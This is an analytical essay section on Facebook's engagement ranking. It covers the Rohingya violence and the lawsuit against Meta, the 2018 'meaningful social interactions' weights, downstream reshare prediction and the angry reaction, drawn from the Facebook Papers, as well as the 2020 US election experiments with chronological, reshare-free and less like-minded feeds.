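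Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concludes that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" content inciting violence against the Rohingya, that the company knew or should have known this, and that the company substantially contributed to the harm. The argument relies partly on documents Haugen leaked. In the most direct example, Facebook staff examined a 2020 video featuring Wirathu, an ultranationalist, anti-Rohingya monk, and found that over 70% of its views came from the software suggesting it after another video. The recommender system thus showed Wirathu to people who had not searched for him, but this was one video, three years after the massacres.

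Amnesty therefore inferred its conclusion about 2017 from how engagement ranking works in general. The inference is plausible, because angry posts tend to attract comments and shares, but the size of the effect is unknown. Someone with Facebook's logs could work out how many more people saw particular posts than would have seen them in chronological order. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", which critics often mention alongside Myanmar, came too late to have contributed to the events of 2017.

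### The lawsuit against Meta

Rohingya refugees sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2021 for at least $150 billion. The Ninth Circuit illustrates their theory with a user who posts a fish curry recipe and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. In this example, the false story gets more shares and angry comments than the recipe, so the software shows it to more people. The attention also encourages the user to write more posts like it.

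The refugees allege that Facebook promoted whatever posts drew engagement, and that hateful posts did. They do not allege that it favored anti-Rohingya posts as such. Their claim is very close to the full-stack argument, in which a system serves its operator faithfully and other people are harmed. But a court considering whether to dismiss a case assumes that plausible allegations are true, and nobody has tested these at trial.

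A district court dismissed the suit because the refugees had filed it too late. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post, and the judges held that matching users with content counts as publishing. They also wrote that their court's precedents had stretched this protection too far. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman (2026) objects that the judges could have decided the appeal on timeliness alone.

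The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). That November, the Ninth Circuit cited its April decision in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), which suggests the decision still stood. The dismissal leaves open whether Facebook contributed to the violence, and it spares Meta a trial that might have made internal documents about Myanmar public.

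### Cheap growth and distant harm

A company can extend its feed to another country at little extra cost. Ranking learns largely from users' behaviour, so it can work in a language that nobody at the company reads. Moderation needs people who know the language, its slurs and the local politics. A company that expands into many countries at once can therefore have effective ranking in a country years before it has effective moderation there.

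Facebook also has little financial reason to close that gap in small, poor markets. For the last quarter of 2017, it reported average revenue per user of $26.76 in the United States and Canada, but $2.54 in Asia-Pacific. The New York Times later reported from the leaked documents that the company allotted the United States 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation. Facebook replied that the figure excluded its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

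The harm in Myanmar was an externality. Rohingya villagers could suffer from what their neighbours or soldiers read on Facebook without using it themselves, and their suffering did not reduce any engagement metric. This supports the claim that a feed can serve its operator while harming other people. But Facebook probably earned very little from hatred in Myanmar and could easily have afforded to hire more Burmese speakers, so indifference to a small market explains its conduct better than a deliberate choice of profit over lives.

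### Evidence from other countries

No experiment isolates the algorithm's share of the violence in Myanmar. The best quantitative evidence linking Facebook to attacks on a minority comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared weekly attacks on refugees across German municipalities with posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD. In simplified form, they estimated:

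attacks(town, week) = β × use(town) × posts(week) + town effect + week effect

The town effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the week effect accounts for national events such as a terrorist attack. A positive β means that when anti-refugee posts increase, attacks rise more in towns where more people use Facebook. Müller and Schwarz found this pattern, which largely disappeared during Facebook and internet outages. Outages have no obvious connection to local hostility towards refugees, so the result is good evidence that social media helped spread the violence.

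It is much weaker evidence about ranking. An outage removes groups, private messages and friends' posts along with the algorithm, so a chronological Facebook might have had the same effect. Also, civilians committed the German attacks, which included property damage, whereas an army led the killing in Myanmar.

The leaked documents on India contain more evidence about recommendations. In February 2019, a Facebook researcher created an account for a fictional user in Kerala and followed every recommendation for three weeks. The New York Times reported that the account filled with hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence. Facebook said the test led it to analyze its recommendations more deeply and make product changes. The test used one account, with no comparison account, and a suicide bombing in Kashmir during those weeks had inflamed Indian politics. The test shows what the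 software could recommend, but not what typical users saw or did.

The documents on Ethiopia mainly concern moderation. CNN reported in October 2021 that employees had repeatedly warned about posts inciting violence there during the civil war, and that an internal report had found the company's countermeasures inadequate. Facebook replied that it had added staff and could now review posts in more local languages. Haugen told the US Senate that engagement-based ranking was fanning ethnic violence in Ethiopia. But the employees' warnings do not show how much ranking increased the reach of dangerous posts, or how many attacks would not have happened without it.

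Experiments on American users also cannot establish whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence in Myanmar, even when they find that ranking had no effect on political attitudes. They changed individual feeds for a few months in a country where Facebook moderated far more heavily, and they did not measure ethnic violence. Ranking could have a small average effect in the United States and still have had a large one in Myanmar, where the danger may have come from a few violent people or from whole communities reading the same rumours at once.

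## Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" ranking

Nobody outside Facebook can say how much its ranking added to the violence in Myanmar. The ranking change the company announced in January 2018 is much better documented. Leaked documents include the weights Facebook chose, why it chose them, its researchers' complaints about the results, and one employee's account of how Mark Zuckerberg responded when she proposed a correction.

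According to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, Frances Haugen leaked more than 1,300 documents. The Wall Street Journal used some of them for its Facebook Files series, which began in September 2021. A consortium of 17 news organizations then reported on redacted copies that Haugen's lawyers had given to Congress, and these became known as the Facebook Papers.

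### Why Facebook changed the ranking

During 2017 people commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook. They also wrote fewer "original broadcast" posts, the company's term for personal updates, continuing a decline that had lasted years. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an article in the Facebook Files, that people inside the company feared users would eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Staff never established the cause, but came to suspect that the feed had too much video and other professional content and too little from friends.

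In public, Zuckerberg presented the change as a matter of users' well-being. Fortune (2018) reported that he told his product teams to stop focusing on "relevant content" and help people have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

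Facebook told investors that its recent changes had cut time spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, according to Nieman Lab. But Zuckerberg also explained to them how the new goal would help the business. News Sniffer's *Facebook Aims to Soothe Wall Street Over News Feed Changes*, a copy of a New York Times report, quotes him as saying, "When you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it." An employee in an internal training video justified the change by citing both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

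Facebook may well have wanted its users to talk to their friends both because it was good for them and because it kept them coming back. These motives conflict only when a kind of interaction keeps people coming back without doing them any good, and the new formula soon led to such a case.

### How the formula scored posts

Facebook staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. In the CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz cites a December 2017 note describing how staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who had responded to them than about how. Many put little value on having a post reshared, because they saw resharing as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

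The staff also analyzed experiments in which some people received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts each kind of feedback would prompt. The weights therefore reflected both what users called meaningful and what would get them to post more. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society objected that the note mentions no survey about the content of the posts and comments.

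The resulting metric, MSI, gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words), and a message or reshare also qualified if it contained a photo or video. Shorter comments earned 15 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the press reports on the formula. Metz reports 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report up to 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

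The example below applies these weights to two invented posts. One announces the birth of a child, and the other blames a local school's problems on immigrants and sets off an argument in the comments.

| Interaction | Points each | Birth announcement | School post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 likes = 120 | 10 likes = 10 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 "love" = 50 | 12 "angry" = 60 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | none | 5 reshares = 25 |
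| Short comments | 15 | 6 comments = 90 | none |
| Significant comments | 30 | none | 20 comments = 600 |
| Total | | 260 | 695 |

The school post gets more than twice as many points as the birth announcement from about a third as many interactions. Without its comments, it would have 95 points, against 170 for the birth announcement. A full-sentence insult counts as a significant comment, but "Congratulations!" is too short to qualify. The formula does not account for whether the commenters enjoyed the exchange or stayed on good terms afterwards.

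The closeness multiplier can reverse the order. If the interactions on the birth announcement are between friends, and we count those at full value, it keeps its 260 points. If the people quarrelling are members of the same group, the school post scores 347.5 and still ranks higher. If they are strangers, it scores 208.5 and ranks lower, although six more significant comments would put it ahead again. The multiplier therefore favored conversations among friends, as Facebook said it wanted, but a longer quarrel could offset the lower multiplier.

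These points measure interactions that have already happened. To rank posts for a particular reader, the software has to predict them, as in the general scoring formula for feeds. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said that the company had tested three strengths of the new scale before launch. Both statements are consistent with the documents. The change gave conversation more weight in a system that already optimized for engagement.

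### Counting the reshares to come

Facebook's ranking also took account of what would happen after a reader passed a post on. Its staff called this "downstream MSI". A post was more likely to appear in someone's feed if the software expected people further along the chain of reshares to comment on it or share it again. In simplified form:

score = expected points from this reader + P(reader reshares) × expected points from everyone the reshare reaches

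Suppose a friend's photo has an expected value of 4 points and a rumour has an expected value of 3, counting only this reader's own reactions, so the photo ranks first. If there is also a 2% chance that the reader will reshare the rumour, and a reshare brings in 100 points on average, the rumour gains 2 points and overtakes the photo. The reader then sees the rumour first because of how other people may respond, even though the software predicts that this reader will respond more to the photo.

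Facebook's researchers found that the ranking favored some of the worst material on the site. In internal memos cited by Hagey and Horwitz, they wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Another internal study, reported by Social Media Today, found that 38% of views of misinformation in links came after at least two reshares, as did 65% of views of misinformation in photos. For content from Facebook Pages, the public profiles of organizations and celebrities, the figure was about 20%. These figures suggest that limiting long chains of reshares would reduce the reach of misinformation more than the reach of ordinary Page content, and that Facebook could do this without judging whether any post was true. They don't show that resharing makes people believe false claims.

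Facebook tried to demote posts that its software classified as harmful by cutting their scores by 50% to 90%. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article, explain why this sometimes failed. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Even a 90% cut would leave a post with a billion points at 100 million, still far above the average.

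If d is the size of the cut, a demoted post with original score s still beats a rival with score t whenever

(1 − d) × s > t

A post whose score is cut by 50% still ranks above a 300-point post if its original score was over 600. With a 90% cut, it still does if its original score was over 3,000. Pushing a billion-point post below 300 would take a cut of more than 99.9999%. Percentage cuts worked for most posts but failed for the few with extreme scores, which were presumably among the most viral. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." A cap on scores would have worked, as would a rule that moved harmful posts to the bottom regardless of score.

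Facebook also weighted live video up to 600 times to encourage people to stream it. According to one document, this caused the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. The company lowered the maximum to 60 as one of its emergency measures after the Capitol riot of January 2021.

### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people attacked BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching a wide audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to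 make bad content or underperform".

BuzzFeed had reason to complain in any case, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook researcher checked the claim in a memo that November, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The correlation may arise partly because widely read articles attract more comments of every kind. The researcher concluded that the incentives Facebook had created would lead some publishers to profit at the expense of their audience's well-being.

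Political parties also complained about the ranking. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with parties across Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

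These reports come from people who had an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks. In a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), an outside check for Poland by Sotrender, a social media analytics firm, found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas earlier a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. This fits the parties' account of what the feed rewarded, but the evidence fits their account of their own behaviour less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing an election and well before the ranking change. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Sotrender looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere.

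Poland's far-right Confederation party did not complain about the ranking. Its social media manager, Tomasz Grabarczyk, called it a "hate algorithm" and added that his party was good at emotional messages. Confederation had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament. A Facebook employee also said that extremist parties in several countries were celebrating the new ranking, according to an NBC report cited by Polskie Radio. Confederation's supporters were unusually young and active online, which could explain much of its success even without the new ranking.

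Statistics from other countries have the same weakness. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that the percentage of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The political crisis alone could explain that rise. In the United States, Kevin Reuning and his co-authors found that shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to shares of Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that they thought the ranking change was a possible cause but said it was difficult to be sure. The shift came towards the end of 2018, many months after the launch.

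Still, the parties' complaints describe a mechanism that experiments on individual users would miss. A party writes the same post for all its followers, so it has a reason to become more negative only if the ranking rewards negativity in most of their feeds. Once it does become more negative, even followers with a chronological feed see the nastier posts. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* reports an experiment that removed reshares from some users' feeds during the 2020 election. This had no detectable effect on those users' beliefs or opinions, but it couldn't undo any change parties had already made in how they wrote posts.

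### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions alongside the like button, and from 2017 its ranking counted each one as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and showed stronger feeling. An employee asked at the time whether the extra weight would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

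The headline of Merrill and Oremus's article, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", suggests that Facebook singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects that love counted just as much, and that readers could easily miss this. Facebook's mistake was to treat every strong reaction as a sign that people wanted more of the same. Zuckerberg even encouraged users to express dislike with the angry reaction, but doing so led the software to show them more posts of that kind.

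In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of all five reactions from 5 to 4. (Techdirt reports that only anger fell to 4, but Merrill and Oremus write that the reactions kept equal weights, and a December 2019 internal note cited by Metz confirms this.) In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. In April 2019, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though it is unclear how widely it used this. Staff also proposed giving "angry", "wow" and "haha" no more weight than a like, or none at all. The plan was stopped at the last minute, and an employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out" because the plan would have treated some emotions differently from others.

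In 2020 further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5, and in September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Before settling on zero, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders. After the change, users' activity did not fall, and data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence".

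This is the clearest evidence in the leak that a harmful feature of the ranking didn't benefit Facebook. But the published reports don't include the size of the drop in harmful content, and Facebook changed other parts of the formula in the same round. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments.

The angry reaction was probably also a smaller problem than its fame suggests. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At 5 points per reaction and 1 per like, the angry reactions would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, the "love" reactions 55 billion and the likes 63 billion. Angry reactions could have mattered more on political posts, where they were concentrated. But in the school post example, setting their weight to zero removes only 60 of the 695 points. The post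 still easily outranks the birth announcement because its comments count 30 points each.

### The correction Zuckerberg would not extend

Removing downstream prediction was a more fundamental change because it affected how posts spread regardless of the emotion they aroused. In early tests, the removal reduced false content on civic and health topics, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook stopped using downstream prediction for posts in those two categories.

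The integrity team, whose job was to limit harmful content, wanted to extend the change beyond civic and health posts and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making such changes. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented this to Zuckerberg as one of several proposals. In an internal memo of April 2020, she told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was willing to test the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

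Limiting the change to civic and health posts also made it less effective abroad. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated staff post, explains that the software for recognizing civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. A rumour that the software did not recognize as civic kept its downstream boost. Staff planned a month-long test of three measures that did not depend on understanding a post. They would slow down posts that were spreading quickly, demote those that had already been through two or more reshares, and remove downstream prediction for everything. They intended to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and visits to the app. The test excluded the United States.

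Facebook had political reasons for rejecting such proposals, in addition to concerns about engagement. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal post from August 2019 about a plan to favor news sources that users had rated as trustworthy. The company decided against reducing low-quality news because it expected accusations of bias against conservatives. Facebook had earlier denied withholding any change to News Feed because of its effect on a political party. Fear of politicians is also a business motive in a broad sense, but it differs from wanting people to comment more, and a better engagement metric would not have removed it.

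In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

### How far to trust the leaked documents

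Many of the internal documents are posts and comment threads from Workplace, Facebook's in-house version of its own product. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the integrity staff warns reporters against taking them too seriously, because anyone at the company could post about anything, often without knowing much about it, and many commenters had no part in the decisions they discussed. Names and job titles are blacked out, so an outsider often can't tell whether a commenter was an expert or someone putting off their own work.

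A May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" shows how a newspaper could report one employee's argument as something Facebook knew. As Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin recount in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, the employee wrote that usage drops immediately when Facebook turns ranking off. The employee also argued that ranking had devalued friendship. On this theory, accepting a friend request from someone whose posts are dull has no downside because the software hides those posts, and people then become less willing to share personal news with so large an audience. Colleagues disagreed with the theory in the comments.

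This criticism is weaker against the documents that matter most here. The list of weights records a decision, and several news organizations reported the main figures. Stepanov attended the meeting her memo describes, and she wrote the memo for colleagues who would act on it. It is good evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, though it gives only her side of the conversation. The April 2019 report is good evidence of what parties told Facebook, but weaker evidence that their claims were true.

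Selection is harder to correct for, because Haugen chose which files to copy. Zuckerberg suggested that the documents were cherry-picked to mislead, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. Even an honest selection by someone worried about harm would contain more warnings than reassurances. So the files can show that a warning existed and reached a certain person, but not how often staff raised alarms that proved groundless. Facebook could have responded by releasing the missing context, such as the measured trade-off between downstream prediction and engagement, though it had good reasons not to publish everything, including its users' privacy.

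Facebook's main reply concerned polarization. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone wrote to the Wall Street Journal, adding that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, argued that if Facebook were the chief cause, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, which it isn't. Both are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. But the internal researchers had made a narrower claim, that the new ranking rewarded outrage and gave publishers and parties a reason to produce it. That could be true even in a country that was already divided.

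Zuckerberg also called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook deliberately promoted anger for profit, because advertisers do not want to appear beside angry posts. Nothing in the reported documents suggests that anyone set out to make users angry, but the formula rewarded long comments, which anger can produce.

### Did the ranking serve Facebook?

By the company's own measures, the new ranking mostly benefited Facebook. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. According to an internal note of November 2019, it increased revenue and time spent looking at News Feed during 2018. But Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined. The two accounts may describe different quantities, since people also use parts of Facebook outside the feed.

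By April 2018, however, the MSI metric was reducing the number of people in India who opened Facebook each day on Android phones, and by September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of visits. Facebook also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said that their feeds had got worse.

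The angry reaction was a poor proxy for both what users valued and what benefited Facebook. For three years the company promoted worse material than it needed to, with no visible benefit to itself, and it lost no activity when it stopped counting the reaction. A system that served Facebook's interests more faithfully would have dropped the signal sooner, so this part of the story is a precedent for badly chosen objectives.

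Downstream prediction comes closer to the case that the full-stack argument needs. Facebook's leadership knew that removing it reduced misinformation, had already removed it for two categories of post, and would extend the removal only depending on how much engagement would be lost. This supports the divergence claim. The evidence would be stronger if the size of the expected loss were public, because refusing to give up 0.1% of all interactions would show a stronger preference for engagement than refusing to give up 5%.

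Some employees doubted that Facebook was acting in its own interest. The "reward outrage" memo compared divisive posts to fast food, which sells well until customers connect it with obesity, and a data scientist described the effects on politics and news as "an increasing liability". If they were right, MSI was a poor proxy for Facebook's long-term revenue as well as for meaningful interaction. The documents don't show whether they were right, because nobody can observe what Facebook would have earned with a less divisive feed. Facebook's later tests of other objectives offer better evidence.

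Facebook eventually moved away from the idea behind the 2018 change. Every's *Facebook's Capitulation* describes "Building the Discovery Engine", a leaked strategy memo by Tom Alison, the head of the Facebook app. To compete with TikTok, the feed would recommend posts from people and organizations that users had no connection with. Four years earlier, Facebook had told the public that viewing too many such posts was bad for them.

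## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook's internal documents show how its staff thought the ranking affected politics, but contain little evidence of its effect on readers' opinions. During the 2020 US presidential election, the company let outside academics test that effect with randomized experiments. They changed the feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers, paid others to leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks, and surveyed both groups about politics.

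### Who ran the studies

Researchers at the company, now called Meta, started the project. They asked Natalie Jomini Stroud, a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, to form an academic team. The founders of Social Science One, an initiative that builds partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended them both, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Fifteen other academics joined them.

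Meta paid for the studies but did not pay the academics. Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking no money from Facebook was "crucial to our independence". However, nine of the academics had past or present financial ties to the company, such as research grants, consulting work or shares. They disclosed these ties in Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, one of the project's later papers.

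The academics chose the research questions and designs. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal or infeasible or violated privacy. The team registered its analysis plans before the data became available. The lead academics had the final say over analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

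Meta had more control over the data. Its staff collected it with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and wrote the code that prepared the raw platform records. The outside researchers reviewed and approved that code, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, but they saw data on the whole platform only in aggregate. Other researchers can now apply to an archive at the University of Michigan for access to the de-identified data.

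Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, independently monitored the project from the inside. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission" (Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). Meta had decided to go ahead with the project and could decline to repeat it. The academics' control over the text also could not protect them from changes Meta made to the platform during the experiments.

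### A chronological feed

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, compared the platforms' usual ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first, the alternative that critics most often propose. Some participants got the chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University (2023).

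Switching to the chronological feed cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. Participants were heavy users to begin with. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). This is good evidence for fidelity, because it shows that the ranking kept people on the platform as the company wanted.

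The effects on content were mixed. The table below starts with the average share of each kind of content and applies the percentage changes that the University of Texas at Austin reported.

| Share of posts in the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
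| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | no decrease |

On Facebook, the ranked feed contained about 75% more uncivil content than the chronological one, which fits the complaint that engagement ranking promotes arguments. But the ranked feed contained about 40% less content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed showed people more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

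None of this detectably changed participants' politics. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* recounts that the researchers had predicted a chronological feed would reduce polarization on political issues. They found no significant effect on issue polarization, affective polarization or political knowledge. The decrease in incivility and the increase in untrustworthy content may have offset each other. Even a true effect of zero would show only that Facebook's ranking was no more polarizing than a chronological feed, and another way of ranking could still be better than both.

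### The emergency measures

The control group had Facebook's ordinary ranking for only part of the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, which were emergency measures it had prepared in advance. It intended them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible while false claims of voter fraud were spreading. Guess and his co-authors did not mention these changes in their paper.

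Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised the problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published in *Science* in September 2024 (recounted in Jackson, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, 2024). They used a separate Meta dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sources over about a year. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the rest of the period. They concluded that the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one.

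Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the ranked feed. If the emergency measures had cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been roughly 3.4% without them (2.6 ÷ 0.76). The chronological feed's 4.4% would still be higher, but by about 28% instead of 69%. This probably overstates the correction, since the drop began almost six weeks into a 13-week experiment. The calculation also assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed, and it combines two definitions of "untrustworthy". Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, whereas the experiment counted any post by a source with two or more reports against it. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

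The original paper warned that its results might have differed under another ranking system. That caveat is fair, but it is too general for readers to learn from it that the system changed halfway through the study. The finding that a chronological feed shows more untrustworthy content probably still holds, but the size of the increase depends on the unusual period in which it was measured.

The criticism is weaker against the results on polarization. The first survey after the election began on 4 November, so if the drop in Bagchi and colleagues' data marks the start of the measures, participants had by then spent nearly six weeks with the earlier ranking. A second survey, in December, fell entirely within the emergency period. However, it is uncertain when the measures began, because Meta has never published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

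Meta showed that it could make its ranking favor reliable news, and later reversed the changes. Some employees say in internal documents and interviews that it did so for the sake of growth, according to Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, which Bagchi and colleagues cite. If the employees are right, this would be a clear case of Facebook's goals diverging from the public interest, but the public record does not include the company's measurements of how the safeguards affected its business.

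### A feed without reshares

The experiment that removed reshares from some users' feeds ran over the same three months. Its results partly support Facebook researchers' earlier finding that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. Removing reshares cut the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It also cut political content by nearly a fifth and political news by more than half.

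Much of the news participants lost was reliable. Guess, who also led this study, pointed out that content from trustworthy sources is more common among reshares than potentially misleading content. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, participants without reshares knew less about recent news, by about 0.07 standard deviations, although it is uncertain whether the same would hold for all users. They also clicked and reacted less, but their polarization did not change significantly.

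This result complicates the case against "downstream MSI", the extra weight Facebook gave to posts that were likely to spread through reshares. It suggests that a cruder restriction on resharing would make people less informed as well as less exposed to misinformation. But the experiment removed every reshare, which is very different from removing that extra weight, so it does not show that Facebook's narrower change would also have made people less informed.

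### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, examined the common theory that feeds polarize users by surrounding them with people who already agree with them. They first measured how common like-minded sources are in feeds. Facebook's software estimated each American user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Friends who scored 0.4 or less counted as liberal, and those who scored 0.6 or more counted as conservative. The score for a Page or group was the average score of its audience.

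The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Most of this content was not explicitly political. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users, again from 24 September to 23 December. For half of them, Facebook demoted all posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, including non-political ones such as holiday photos, as strongly as it could without leaving some feeds almost empty. This group saw an average of 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. The like-minded share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources on the other political side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, but the share from sources that leaned neither way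 rose most.

The feeds became a little more civil, and the share of posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. Participants spent about the same amount of time on Facebook. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than people in the control group to react to it or comment on it, which partly offset the change.

The surveys after the election measured eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity of political views and belief in false claims about the election, and none changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each outcome, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 preregistered comparisons among subgroups, such as people with more or less extreme views.

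The experiment only reduced like-minded content, because the researchers considered it unethical to increase it. If someone has spent ten years in a one-sided feed, a few months of a more balanced one may change little, even if the one-sided feed helped form their opinions. The result is therefore strong evidence that reducing like-minded content does not quickly reduce polarization, but weaker evidence that such content never polarized anyone.

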